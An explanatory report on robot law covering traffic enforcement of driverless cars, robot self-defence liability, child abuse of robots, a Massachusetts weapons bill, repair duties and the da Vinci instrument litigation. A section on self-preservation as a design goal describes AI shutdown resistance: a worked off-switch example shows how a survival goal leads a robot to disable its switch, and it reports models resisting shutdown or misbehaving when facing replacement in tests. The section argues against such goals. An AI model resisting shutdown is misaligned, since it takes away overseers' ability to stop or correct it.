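California police can now cite a driverless car for breaking traffic law by sending its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, according to the office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), the bill's author. Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reports that the law sets no specific punishment for a company that collects many notices. The department decides how they affect the company's permit.

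A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed why a phone line might not be enough. According to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, the power cut reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars, and emergency workers waited up to 53 minutes when they tried to reach the companies. Cortese wrote the second statute, SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. Its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028.

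SB 1246 requires manufacturers to have enough staff and communications capacity to help many cars at once. They must immediately send a technician when a car is blocking traffic or emergency access, or when emergency officials request one. The technician must have the authority and ability to move or tow the car.

The statute also covers cars that AB 1777's override rule misses because they have no steering wheel or pedals. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), remote staff must be able to move such a car as emergency workers direct, put it in neutral so that the workers can push it, or turn it off and keep it in place. If none of this clears the obstruction, the manufacturer must send a technician or a tow truck. The state may not permit the deployment of a commercial driverless car that fails to comply.

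The largest penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, which a court can impose on a manufacturer for each commercial driverless car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. But the 30 minutes start only when an official requests a technician. If a robotaxi blocks a fire engine at 1:00 and the crew spends ten minutes trying to have it moved remotely before requesting a technician, this penalty becomes available only after 1:40, long after a patient in cardiac arrest would have died.

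Manufacturers therefore need an incentive to act within the first half hour, but the statute gives them a weaker one. A city or county can seek up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician immediately. In setting either penalty, the court must consider how serious the consequences were and whether the company had done it before, and it may consider causes outside the company's control. A violation is not a crime under the statute, so a manufacturer faces a lighter penalty than the jail term NHTSA mentioned for human drivers.

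Legislative staff criticized an earlier version of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) called the requirement that outside contractors employ at least 50 technicians "seemingly arbitrary", because a small towing company nearby might arrive sooner. It also warned that emergency officials could receive too many alerts if a fault in only a few cars counted as a fleetwide emergency. The final text accepts towing companies that work with the police or transport agencies, and limits fleetwide emergencies to faults that affect a substantial number of cars in one area.

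These rules cover how manufacturers get their cars out of the way, but not when a firefighter may break one. Fire crews generally have the power to damage property that obstructs them, and necessity would cover many of the remaining cases. A robot protection law should still expressly exempt fire crews. The San Francisco crew had seconds to decide whether to smash the Cruise car's window and could not have waited for a technician.

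## What a robot may do to protect itself

Unlike people, robots have no legal right to defend themselves against an attacker. If a delivery robot injured a vandal, a court would ask whether the operator was entitled to protect its property in that way. *Beyond Asimov* (Murphy and Woods, 2009) explains that the robot itself would not be on trial because it is legally a product, so its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does.

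The table lists the main ways a robot can protect itself, roughly in order of risk to people.

| What the robot does | How it could hurt someone | Who would usually answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids risky places | It bumps into someone on the detour | The operator, if it planned or supervised the route carelessly |
| Retreats | It reverses into someone | The operator, or the maker if the sensors were defective |
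| Calls for help | Staff or police treat an innocent person as an attacker | The operator, for careless staff; anyone who knowingly makes a false report |
| Records | Footage exposes or misidentifies someone | The operator, mainly under privacy law |
| Sounds an alarm | It damages hearing, or startles someone into traffic | The operator, and the maker if the alarm is too loud by design |
| Resists, by locking its lid or pulling free | It traps a hand or drags someone | The maker for the design, the operator for using it |
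| Uses force | It injures someone on purpose | Whoever built in or enabled the response, possibly in a criminal court |

Whether a robot should first back away or stop and call its operator depends on its design. A heavy robot that reverses without seeing behind it is more dangerous than one that stands still and calls its operator.

For most of these injuries, the victim would have to show that the operator was careless or the robot defective. If the robot used force, however, a court could treat the injury as intentional, because someone decided in advance that the machine should strike people. Regulators can also act when nobody meant any harm. CRASAR, a research centre for rescue robots, mentions a Swedish company that was fined after its robot injured a worker.

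### Murphy and Woods's Third Law

Asimov's Third Law requires robots to protect themselves, but Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, and David Woods, who studies how people work with machines, found that many expensive robots couldn't. A bomb-disposal robot often depended entirely on a tired operator watching delayed video, which Murphy and Woods compared to an astronaut having to ask mission control for permission to duck. Yet a cheap Roomba vacuum cleaner detects stairs in time to avoid falling down them.

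In "Beyond Asimov: The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics", Robin Murphy and David Woods rewrote all three of Asimov's laws. Their first law says that people may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second says that a robot must respond to people "as appropriate for their roles". The third says that a robot must have enough autonomy to protect its own existence, as long as this allows a "smooth transfer of control" to others and is consistent with the first two laws.

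In *Want responsible robotics?* (2009), Woods gives the example of a robot at a ledge, which should not drive off unless a person needs it to. *Science Fiction's Robotics Laws Need Reality Check* applies the same idea to a Mars rover at a cliff.

Suppose a rescue robot is crossing a damaged floor at one metre per second, and a hole comes into view 1.5 metres ahead. The video reaches the operator half a second late, she takes a second to react, and her command takes another half second to arrive. The robot would travel two metres in those two seconds, so it would fall into the hole before the order to stop arrived.

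Engineers have known how to prevent this since the 1960s. Under *guarded motion*, an operator drives the robot, but its onboard software blocks dangerous moves unless she explicitly orders them. If the software reacts in a fifth of a second, the robot travels only 20 centimetres before it starts to brake. It then shows her the hole and waits. If she knows a survivor is below, she can order the robot down, even though the fall may wreck it.

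A smooth transfer of control to the operator matters as much as the robot's protective reflex. An operator who isn't told why the robot stopped might assume a fault and restart it, or waste time struggling with the controls. Murphy and Woods also want robots to cope with losing contact, for instance by returning to their starting point when the signal fails. They attribute the slow spread of such features to cost, since customers tend to underestimate how often things go wrong and won't pay for extra sensors.

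Their proposal allows that people may not always have complete control, such as when aircraft software overrides a pilot because there is too little time to react. This allowance needs a limit. Overriding the pilot makes sense because a plane can't stop in midair, but a sidewalk robot usually can stop, so its software has no comparable reason to refuse an order to halt.

*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that both Asimov's laws and the rewritten ones assume a robot can make moral decisions, when those decisions are grounded in the interdependence of human and machine. This is a little unfair to Murphy and Woods, who place responsibility on the people behind the robot. But a robot would need a lot of judgment to follow their second law, because it would have to distinguish a thief from a firefighter who is dragging it aside.

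### A robot that avoids children

The best-known test of avoidance took place in a shopping complex in Osaka, where children kept attacking a robot called Robovie 2. The roboticist Dražen Brščić and three colleagues described it in "Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots" (2015). When someone blocked the robot's path, it politely asked them to move, and went the other way if they ignored it. Groups of children sometimes followed the robot and blocked it again. Some then kicked and punched it, and a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle, according to Kate Darling's IEEE Spectrum article "Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System".

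Brščić and colleagues used these observations to build a statistical model of when abuse occurs. Abuse happened mostly when children were in groups and no adults were nearby. The robot estimated the risk from how long an interaction had lasted, how crowded the area was, and whether the people around it were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. The researchers combined the model with a simulation of pedestrian movement so that the robot could predict abuse and leave before it began. It headed for a busier area or a taller person, on the assumption that an adult would step in.

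In the mall trial, the robot suffered less abuse when it used the system. It didn't touch or frighten anyone, so avoidance is the obvious first choice for a designer. But a robot can't work while it is escaping. A delivery robot that turned away from every group of schoolchildren would often arrive late, and some streets have no adults for it to move toward.

Height is also a crude substitute for age, because a wheelchair user or a short adult could measure less than 1.4 metres. A shop's robot that avoided such customers might expose its operator to a discrimination claim. A robot that hurries towards a crowd must also move slowly enough, and detect people well enough, to avoid hitting anyone.

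Interviews with children who had abused the robot suggest that thinking of it as alive would not have stopped them. Of these children, 74% called it human-like and only 13% machine-like, and half believed that their behaviour was stressful or painful for it.

### Calls, cameras and alarms

A robot that can't get away can ask its operator's staff or people nearby for help. IEEE Spectrum's *Can robots keep humans from abusing other robots?* describes an experiment in which participants worked with three small Cozmo robots on a building task. A researcher posing as another participant insulted one of the robots when it made mistakes, then shook it and threw it across the table. In one version the other two robots ignored this, and in another they turned towards the mistreated robot and acted sad.

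Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) report in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that the sad reactions did prompt people to help. They caution that the experiment took place in a laboratory with small robots and only two people present. On a street, a bystander who confronts an attacker could get hurt. The attacker would be mainly to blame, but an operator would be wise to have its robots call staff rather than seek help from strangers.

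Recording rarely injures anyone directly. Murphy and Woods recommend that robots carry a "black box" that shows what they were doing when something went wrong. Such a record would help an innocent pedestrian as much as the operator. If one had existed for the robot that ran into Li Gordon-Washington in Philadelphia, it could have settled who hit whom. An operator that also records sound takes a larger legal risk, because some states, including Pennsylvania, restrict recording private conversations without everyone's consent.

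A loud alarm can damage a person's hearing. The US occupational health institute NIOSH recommends that workers spend no more than about half a minute a day at 115 decibels, so a siren that loud would be a poor choice for a robot that children lean over. A spoken warning is safer. Murphy and Woods suggest that a police robot might announce that interfering with it may be a violation.

Nishiwaki and colleagues tested something between a warning and a threat by programming a Robovie-II robot to act angry when a child stood in its way. They compared three styles of anger with calm requests to move. In the "furious" style, the robot spoke loudly and fast, swung an arm from side to side, and turned on the spot. In the "quiet" style, it looked down and said less, in a voice louder than normal but lower in pitch. In the "scolding" style, it lectured the child.

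The anger the robot showed depended on a score that began at 0 and rose by 2 points for each second that someone blocked the robot, up to a maximum of 100. The score fell by half a point for each second that nobody did. The robot showed mild anger from 65 points and strong anger from 95, so a child who refused to move saw the first after about 33 seconds and the second after about 48.

Twenty-three Japanese children aged seven to nine each met all four versions of the robot, which wore a different hat and name tag each time. An adult helper first showed the child how to block the robot and then withdrew to a corner. The children blocked the calm robot 4.65 times on average and the furious one 2.91 times, a drop of 37%. Quiet anger and scolding did not significantly change the number of blocks, and none of the styles significantly shortened the total time children spent in the robot's way.

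The 37% figure makes the case for angry robots look stronger than it is. An adult had invited the children to misbehave, and few of them did anything worse than stand in front of the robot. Some found its anger entertaining, and one said, "I felt sorry for [the robot], but I give priority to curiosity." The anger may have worked by frightening children, since nine of the 23 described the furious robot as scary.

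Nishiwaki and colleagues ask who should be responsible if a robot's anger frightens a child too much, but do not answer. In American law the operator would probably owe nothing for a brief fright, since courts seldom compensate distress without physical injury or outrageous conduct. If the child ran into the road and a car hit her, the parents could argue that the operator should have foreseen it. A robot that swings its arm near a child's face could also injure the child directly.

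### Force and the spring gun

Long before delivery robots existed, American courts settled the main question about machines that injure people to protect property. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had broken into repeatedly. In 1967, after boarded windows and no-trespassing signs had failed to keep intruders out, Edward tied a shotgun to a bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom door. He first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion, and there was no warning about the gun.

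Marvin Katko broke in to take old bottles and jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun destroyed part of his leg. He pleaded guilty to a minor theft and paid a $50 fine, then sued the Brineys. A jury awarded him $30,000, including $10,000 in punitive damages.

In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award, quoting a legal treatise which says that the law places "a higher value upon human safety than upon mere rights in property". An owner may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone just to protect his belongings, either in person or by leaving a machine to do it in his absence. He may use a machine this way only if the intruder also threatens somebody's safety, in circumstances that would justify the owner in using such force himself.

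A delivery robot alone on a sidewalk is in the same position as the farmhouse, because only property is at stake. If it seriously injured a vandal, the operator would probably lose in court as the Brineys did, even if the vandal was guilty and the robot was worth $10,000.

A robot's maker might reply that a spring gun fires at anyone, while a robot has cameras and can choose its target. The California Supreme Court relied on a spring gun's inability to choose in *People v. Ceballos* (1974), when it upheld the conviction of a man whose trap gun in his garage had shot a teenager. The court warned that such devices endanger children, firefighters and police, and that they "are without mercy or discretion".

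Better sensors would address only part of this objection. Even a robot that never mistook a firefighter for a burglar would have no right to shoot the burglar, because a human guard has no such right.

The law on milder force is less clear. A guard may usually pull a vandal off an employer's property if asking the vandal to stop has failed or would be useless. The Model Penal Code also permits some devices that protect property, such as a spiked fence. The device must not create a substantial risk of death or serious injury, and using it must be reasonable in the circumstances. It must also be a kind customarily used for the purpose, or the owner must take care to warn intruders. A delivery robot that gave a weak electric shock might pass this test if it carried clear warnings.

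A legislature should prohibit robots from shocking people to protect themselves. A woman might pull at a robot because it is pressing a boy against a wall. The robot might mistake her for a vandal and shock her, which would stop her from saving him. Resisting her, by locking its wheels or driving harder against her pull, would crush the boy. A robot should therefore stop driving its motors when someone grabs it, unless stopping would put a person in danger. The operator may lose a robot to a thief as a result, but it can insure against that.

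Passive resistance is much safer. A strong lid, a heavy base or a part that is difficult to remove makes theft harder without the robot using force against anyone. The maker would still be liable if a lid closed on a child's fingers.

### The Massachusetts Responsible Robotics Act

A Massachusetts bill would ban the most dangerous forms of robot self-defence. The state's House of Representatives passed H.5444, often called the Responsible Robotics Act, by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, according to House Speaker Ron Mariano's statement *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). The bill would prohibit making, selling, possessing or operating a robotic device that carries a weapon. It would also prohibit people from using a robot to threaten to commit a crime, to criminally harass anyone, or to physically restrain anyone or try to.

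The bill's supporters were mainly concerned about people who turn robots into weapons. In Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026), Representative Michael Day cites a Tennessee case in which authorities caught a man preparing to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb. But the bill would also cover a robot armed for its own protection. The definition of a weapon in Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* covers devices made to kill, injure or incapacitate people, or to threaten them with such harm, including chemical irritants. The bill would make a delivery robot with pepper spray illegal and, on an ordinary reading, one with a stun gun too.

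The ban on restraint would prohibit a security robot from pinning a vandal until the police arrived. An ordinary siren would probably remain legal, though one designed to cause pain might count as a weapon. The bill would not cover a robot that used its own body to shove someone, for example with an arm made for lifting boxes, because the robot would carry no weapon and restrain nobody. The victim would have to rely on the general law of assault and negligence.

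According to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, a summary by the law firm Mintz, the bill combines criminal penalties with a right for victims to sue. It exempts defence work and would let police use robots for tasks such as bomb disposal or in emergencies involving an imminent threat. The attorney general could grant waivers for research and education. An earlier version set fines of $5,000 to $25,000, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts, and was supported by the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Companies that sell robots for ordinary work have good commercial reasons to keep weapons off them.

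The bill does not appear to have become law. It was still with the Senate's budget committee on 16 July 2026, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*, and the formal session was due to end on 31 July. A copy of LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) from 2 September still gives 21 May as the bill's date, which suggests that the Senate had not acted on it. An earlier version died at the end of 2024, according to BillTrack50's *MA H4832* (2024). California's legislature passed a similar bill that year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it restricted the police too much.

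### Should self-preservation be a design goal?

A robot can protect itself without having a will to live. It can detect stairs, avoid puddles and return to its charger before the battery runs out, and each of these is a specific response to a specific danger. These responses usually make people safer too, because a robot that falls downstairs may hit someone.

A general goal of staying in operation is much riskier. Software that plans ahead could treat any threat to that goal, including a person reaching for the off switch, as a problem to solve. Leaving the goal out doesn't fully remove the risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so even a simple task can give a capable planner a reason to avoid shutdown. In tests, some AI models have resisted being shut down.

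Russell and three colleagues argue in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017) that a robot will leave its off switch alone if it is unsure what people want and treats their decision to press the switch as information about that. An example with invented numbers shows how this works and how a survival goal would affect the result.

Suppose a warehouse robot plans to move a shelf. It estimates an 80% chance of helping people, for a gain of 10, and a 20% chance of harming them, for a loss of 20. If the robot disables its off switch and moves the shelf, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it leaves the switch working, and a person who knows the facts presses it only when the plan is harmful, the loss never occurs and the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone.

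Suppose the robot also has a survival goal that subtracts *c* points whenever someone switches it off. Leaving the switch working is now worth 8 − 0.2*c*, while disabling it is still worth 4. If *c* is greater than 20, the robot does better by disabling the switch, although nothing about the shelf or the people has changed. A small survival goal might do no harm here, but a designer would have to know in advance how small to make it for every situation the robot could meet.

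The result also depends on people pressing the switch for good reasons. If vandals or children often press it for fun, a robot designed only to complete its task may do better by ignoring the switch. An emergency stop should therefore operate at a lower level than the planning software, so that it works whatever the software has calculated.

Plain-language instructions are a poor replacement for such a stop. Modern AI models can follow written rules, so a maker could tell a robot to protect itself unless a person is in danger. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested how often AI models given such rules agreed with people about which actions were undesirable. The best result was 84.3% agreement, or about one disagreement in every six judgements. Newer models may do better, but a person should be able to stop a robot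 that is hurting them without first having to convince it that it is.

Even harmless reflexes can interfere with an emergency stop. A robot that avoids vandals by backing away from people who approach quickly would also back away from someone running to press its stop button. Makers should therefore test self-protection and the emergency stop together. If a robot's retreat would keep the button out of reach, it needs a stop that works from a distance, or it should stand still.

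## How long a robot should be kept working

A robot that escapes accidents and vandalism can still stop working because its maker closes a server or stops supplying parts, as Sony did for its old Aibo robot dogs. A ban on damaging robots doesn't cover this, so a legislature that wants robots to last has to set a support period, during which the maker must supply updates, parts or online services. It also has to decide when an old robot becomes too dangerous to keep.

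### Jibo and Moxie

Jibo was a talking tabletop robot that cost about $900. Its maker had raised $73 million in venture capital, according to *Jibo's goodbye* (Meekins, 2019). Owners were still receiving new features in the first half of 2018, but on 14 November the company shut down and sold its assets to an investment firm (Zeus News, *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*).

The following March, an update made the robots play a farewell speech saying that the servers would close and that Jibo would then be able to do less. Gizmodo's *Failed Robot Toy Jibo Tells Users Goodbye* took this to mean that Jibo would lose functions such as answering simple questions. Nobody gave the owners a date. Nearly three months later the robots worked much as before, and people who had grown fond of them still didn't know how long that would last.

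Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children, depended even more on its maker, Embodied, because the language model behind its conversations ran on cloud servers. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because a funding round had failed, and that Moxie would probably stop working within days. Only people who had bought one in the previous 30 days would get a refund, according to the Latin Times (2024). Aftermath reports that Embodied told parents paying in instalments it could do nothing about their payment plans.

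Children lost a companion, and Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) pointed out that parents had to explain the loss as well as bear the cost. Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain it. Moxie had also helped autistic users practise communicating and managing their emotions, according to an AppleInsider writer with an autistic son.

Embodied later released OpenMoxie, free software that lets an owner run the robot from a home computer. Some families could use it to keep their robot working, but they needed the technical skill to install it and an account with another company's AI service.

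A legal duty to keep the servers running would have done little for these families, because Embodied had no money to run them. Such failures are common enough to plan for. Jibo, Anki and the maker of the home robot Kuri all failed within about a year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*. The law therefore has to make companies prepare while they are still solvent. Suppose serving one robot costs $5 a month. A maker could put $300 in trust at each sale to cover five years, but a $799 robot would then cost about $1,100, and fewer families could afford it. Requiring a basic mode that works without the internet would probably cost less, though the robot might no longer be able to hold a conversation.

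### Michael Straight's exoskeleton

Michael Straight, a jockey, lost the use of his legs in a racing accident in 2009. From 2014 he walked with a ReWalk exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn on the legs. The exoskeleton takes a step when it senses the wearer leaning forward, so it has some independence, though much less than a delivery robot.

The exoskeleton stopped working in June 2024. The fault was in a tiny part connecting a battery to the watch that controls the machine, and the manufacturer, Lifeward, refused to repair it. Straight told the Sun Journal that he spent three months pleading with the company, whose staff repeatedly said they no longer maintained machines more than five years old. "It was like being paralyzed all over again," he said. The machine had cost about $100,000, and Straight put the price of the battery at $20. He could walk with it again only after journalists took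 up his case.

Lifeward was still in business, so a duty to repair could have worked. A five-year limit may have a safety reason, since an exoskeleton that fails can drop its wearer. That risk is a reason to inspect an old machine and replace worn parts, but a weak one for refusing to fix a watch, unless the company had found that the rest of the machine was unsafe.

### What repair and update laws cover

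The EU's repair directive (2024/1799) has applied since 31 July 2026. It requires manufacturers to repair certain consumer products, free or at a reasonable price, even after the seller's guarantee has expired. Manufacturers may not use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason, or refuse to repair a product merely because someone else has repaired it before.

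The duty covers only products for which other EU laws already set repair requirements, including washing machines, fridges, phones and vacuum cleaners. Companion robots aren't on the list. Even robot vacuum cleaners aren't covered, because the directive refers to a 2013 regulation on vacuum cleaners that excludes robot models. The EU could add robots by setting repair requirements for them and extending the list.

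Under EU sales law, a shop is liable for at least two years if a consumer product is faulty. One part of the directive does help robot buyers, by adding a year when they choose repair over replacement. The claim is against the shop, so buyers can still make it if the maker goes out of business.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers many more robots. From 11 December 2027, makers of products that connect to a network must fix security flaws throughout a support period based on how long people can expect to use the product. The period must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter, and buyers must be able to see when it ends. However, the act doesn't require makers to keep running the services that make a robot useful, so a company could shut down the servers that generate a robot's conversation and still comply.

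The act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU safety rules, and so it wouldn't cover Straight's exoskeleton or a surgical robot.

American repair laws differ by state. Minnesota's, in force since July 2024, applies to most products that depend on digital electronics, so it probably covers companion robots. Makers must offer owners and independent repairers the parts, tools and manuals they give their authorised repairers. They don't have to supply parts they no longer have, or keep a server running. The law also exempts medical devices.

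In 2022, Colorado made an exception to the usual treatment of medical equipment by passing a repair law for powered wheelchairs, which took effect in 2023. California passed its own wheelchair law in 2024. These laws let a wheelchair user or a local mechanic obtain the parts and software needed for a repair. They wouldn't have helped Straight, because an exoskeleton isn't a wheelchair. A federal copyright exemption, in place since 2021, wouldn't have been enough either. It allows people to bypass software locks on medical devices to repair them, but doesn't require anyone to sell them parts.

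| Machine | EU duty to repair | EU minimum security support | US state repair laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion robot | No | Yes, from December 2027 | Probably, in states with broad laws |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | No | Yes, from December 2027 | Probably, in states with broad laws |
| Exoskeleton for a paralysed person | No | No | Generally no |
| Surgical robot | No | No | Generally no |

The machines whose loss does the most harm have the weakest repair rights. Legislators have a reason to treat medical devices differently, because a bad repair can injure a patient. But leaving a device unrepaired can also injure a patient. Delivery robots raise a different problem, because the companies that build them often run them too, leaving no customer to ask for parts.

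### The ten lives of a surgical instrument

A legal dispute over the da Vinci surgical robot shows the conflict between a long working life and human safety. The robot's arms hold detachable instruments called EndoWrists, such as scissors and forceps, which bend like a human wrist. Its maker, Intuitive, installs a counter in each one. In *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Judge Lucy Koh (2026) writes that the counter typically starts at ten "lives" and loses one each time the instrument is activated, however briefly or gently the surgeon uses it. At zero, the instrument stops working.

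Intuitive says the limit protects patients. Its lawyers, Michael, Hill and colleagues (2025), argue in *Brief of Appellee* that cables and pulleys small enough for a tool millimetres wide wear out quickly. They say early versions barely lasted one or two uses, and the engineers eventually made one that hospitals could sterilise and use ten times without its performance declining.

The limit also makes money for Intuitive. One of the company's founding business plans, which Koh quotes, proposed earning recurring revenue from "high margin" instruments that hospitals could reuse only as often as the company allowed. In the third quarter of 2026, instruments and accessories brought in $1.80 billion of Intuitive's $3.05 billion in revenue.

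Rebotix found a way to reset the counter by opening the instrument and modifying its electronics. In 2019 Surgical Instrument Service (SIS), a family-run repair business, began selling this service to hospitals for 40% less than the price of a new instrument. Rebotix had tested a representative sample through 29 uses and a smaller sample through more than 50, and reported no material deterioration. SIS pointed out that Intuitive's marketing department had set the target number of uses, and that Intuitive had tested the instruments' safety only up to that number.

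Michael and colleagues reply that opening an instrument can leave debris that falls into the patient, and that the new electrical connections can give shocks. They write that one instrument modified by Rebotix malfunctioned during surgery, and that Rebotix never answered Intuitive's requests for clinical proof of safety. A surgeon who testified as an expert for SIS called some of the risks "terrifying", though he had never used the modified instruments.

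About six hospitals used the service for some six months, and the trial evidence included no sign of harm to patients. This is only partly reassuring, because even if the true injury rate were 1 in 100, the hospitals would have had about a 5% chance of seeing no injuries in 300 operations. Confirming that an injury is rare takes thousands of operations, or bench tests that reliably predict what happens in patients.

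Intuitive itself has since raised the limit on five force-measuring instruments from six uses to 15, and it expects to raise the limits on certain core instruments in 2027 (Intuitive, 2026). This shows that use limits on such tools can change, but it doesn't prove that the old limits were too low. Intuitive attributes the longer lives of its core instruments to better designs and rigorous testing, so an older instrument might not last as long as a newer one.

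### When a repair becomes remanufacturing

Guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised in May 2024 explains the difference between servicing a medical device and remanufacturing it. Servicing returns the device to its maker's specifications. Remanufacturing significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use, and whoever does it takes on a manufacturer's duties. Sharpening a pair of surgical scissors is usually servicing, but giving them more uses than the FDA cleared can amount to making a different device.

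According to Intuitive, the FDA applied this approach to both sides. In 2015 it sent Rebotix a letter listing 51 deficiencies in its application to sell modified instruments. It also refused to let Intuitive raise its own use limits based on internal tests, and required the company to submit the data and seek clearance. Rebotix and another company later obtained clearance for modified instruments, so independent firms can extend an instrument's life if they provide the evidence.

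This is a sensible model for other dangerous robots. A regulator can ask for the same proof of safety from anyone who wants to extend a machine's life, whether or not they made it. The proof still costs the original maker less, because it already has the designs and test records. A repair law could reduce that advantage by making the maker share the specifications repairers need for their tests.

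### The state of the litigation

When Intuitive found out what SIS was doing, it warned the hospitals that they were breaking their contracts and that it might stop servicing their da Vinci robots. They all stopped using SIS. A hospital could therefore have lost its whole robot over a dispute about a pair of scissors. In a separate lawsuit, a hospital alleged that Intuitive had remotely shut down its robot in the middle of an operation after the hospital considered another company's service contract, according to Axios' *Hospitals are taking on a surgical robot "monopoly"* (2021). The hospital said the surgeon had to switch to open surgery.

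SIS sued in 2021, claiming that Intuitive used its dominance in surgical robots to force hospitals to buy its instruments. At the trial in January 2025, the judge ruled that SIS had to prove, among other things, that hospitals generally didn't know about the restrictions when they bought their robots. SIS conceded that it had no evidence of this, and lost the case.

The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit reversed that judgment on 13 August 2026. Koh reasoned that a buyer's knowledge of the restrictions matters only if the buyer could have chosen another robot, and SIS's expert had put Intuitive's share of the relevant American market above 99%. *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Surgical Robot Antitrust Fight* (Kim, 2026) reports that the full court declined Intuitive's request for reconsideration on 22 October. The case now returns to the trial court unless the Supreme Court takes it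 up.

Hospitals brought a class action of their own. In October 2026 Intuitive agreed to pay $450 million and change some of its conduct to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing. A court still has to approve the settlement.

Neither case has settled whether ten uses is the right limit. The appeals court expressly took no view on whether Intuitive's controls served patient safety. Competition law can stop a company from abusing its power over repairs, but it is a poor way to determine when a tool wears out.

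### When an old instrument is more dangerous than a new one

An example with invented figures shows how to compare the two risks. Suppose each operation uses one instrument, and a few new instruments have factory defects that show up on first use. First uses then cause 30 injuries per 100,000, and the second through tenth uses each cause 2 per 100,000. After that, wear adds 0.5 per 100,000 with every use, so the eleventh causes 2.5 and the twelfth causes 3.

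Over ten uses, the risks add up to 30 + 9 × 2 = 48, an average of 4.8 injuries per 100,000 operations. The table shows the average under longer limits.

| Hospital replaces the instrument after | Injuries per 100,000 operations |
|---|---|
| 10 uses | 4.8 |
| 14 uses | 4.4 |
| 20 uses | 4.8 |
| 29 uses | 6.2 |

Extending the limit from ten uses to 14 makes patients safer, because hospitals open fewer new instruments and so encounter fewer factory defects. An extra use lowers the average risk per use as long as its own risk is below the average up to that point, which is true of the fourteenth use but not the fifteenth. A limit above 20 uses would leave patients worse off than the original limit.

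Without factory defects, if the first use causes only 2 injuries per 100,000 operations, like each of the next nine, every extension beyond ten uses raises the average injury rate. The average rises from 2.0 over ten uses to about 2.4 over 14. But if an instrument costs $3,000, extending its life from ten uses to 14 also saves about $8.6 million per 100,000 operations, with roughly 0.4 additional injuries. A hospital might prevent more injuries than that by spending the money on nurses, so putting human safety first can sometimes mean keeping an older instrument in use.

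SIS and Intuitive in effect disagree about how fast the risk rises after the tenth use. Rebotix's results suggest that it rises more slowly than in this example. But Intuitive's warnings about debris and shocks suggest that the reset itself adds a risk, which a test of wear alone would not detect.

The comparison also assumes that a replacement is available. For Straight, the alternative to an old exoskeleton was a wheelchair. He could weigh the risk of a fall against the chance to walk, and he would bear the consequences himself. A patient under anaesthetic can't inspect the scissors, so the law has more reason to limit the use of surgical instruments than to stop an informed adult from using an old exoskeleton.

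### Security updates

A robot in perfect mechanical condition can still become dangerous if nobody repairs its software. The older the robot is, the more time attackers have had to find its flaws. Australia's ABC reported that in May 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the machines' speakers. A vacuum cleaner can't do much physical damage, but someone who took control of a heavy delivery robot could drive it into people.

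Any duty to keep a robot working should therefore include security updates for as long as the robot is connected to a network. When the updates end, the owner should be able to disconnect the robot and keep using the functions that work offline. If a robot can't work offline, its owner must choose between an insecure robot and one that doesn't work, which is another reason to require a basic offline mode from the start. The emergency stop must also work in that mode.

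Makers can also use security as an excuse to shut out repairers. In May 2026, Intuitive announced stronger encryption for its instruments, which it presented as protection for hospitals and patients. The encryption may well keep attackers out, but it could also prevent a repairer with FDA clearance from resetting a counter. A legislature could let makers lock safety-critical software if they give access to any repairer the regulator has approved.

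### Keeping software without running it

When a company can't afford to keep a system running, it can still keep a copy. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of those it used heavily inside the company. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who had them, along with suitable software and computers, could run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it expressed about future models, but it did not promise to act on them.

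Anthropic gave several reasons. Some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users valued particular models, and researchers might want to study old ones. It also thought models might have interests of their own. It continues to retire models because the cost of keeping them available to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number. Storing a model is far cheaper. A terabyte of ordinary cloud storage costs about $25 a month, while running a large model for the public takes many expensive processors.

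The promise is voluntary, and Anthropic made it only for as long as the company exists. A similar promise from Embodied would have ended when the company closed, just when Moxie's owners needed it. A law for robots could instead require makers to deposit their server software with an independent archive before the first sale, and let owners use the software if the company closes. The archive wouldn't need to hold recordings of children, because families could keep their robot's memory on a drive at home.

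## Writing a robot protection law and testing it on cases

An offence of attacking robots needs more careful wording than duties to repair robots or archive their software. Those duties fall on companies, which have lawyers to interpret them, while the offence would apply to everyone who meets a robot, including children, protesters and frightened pedestrians.

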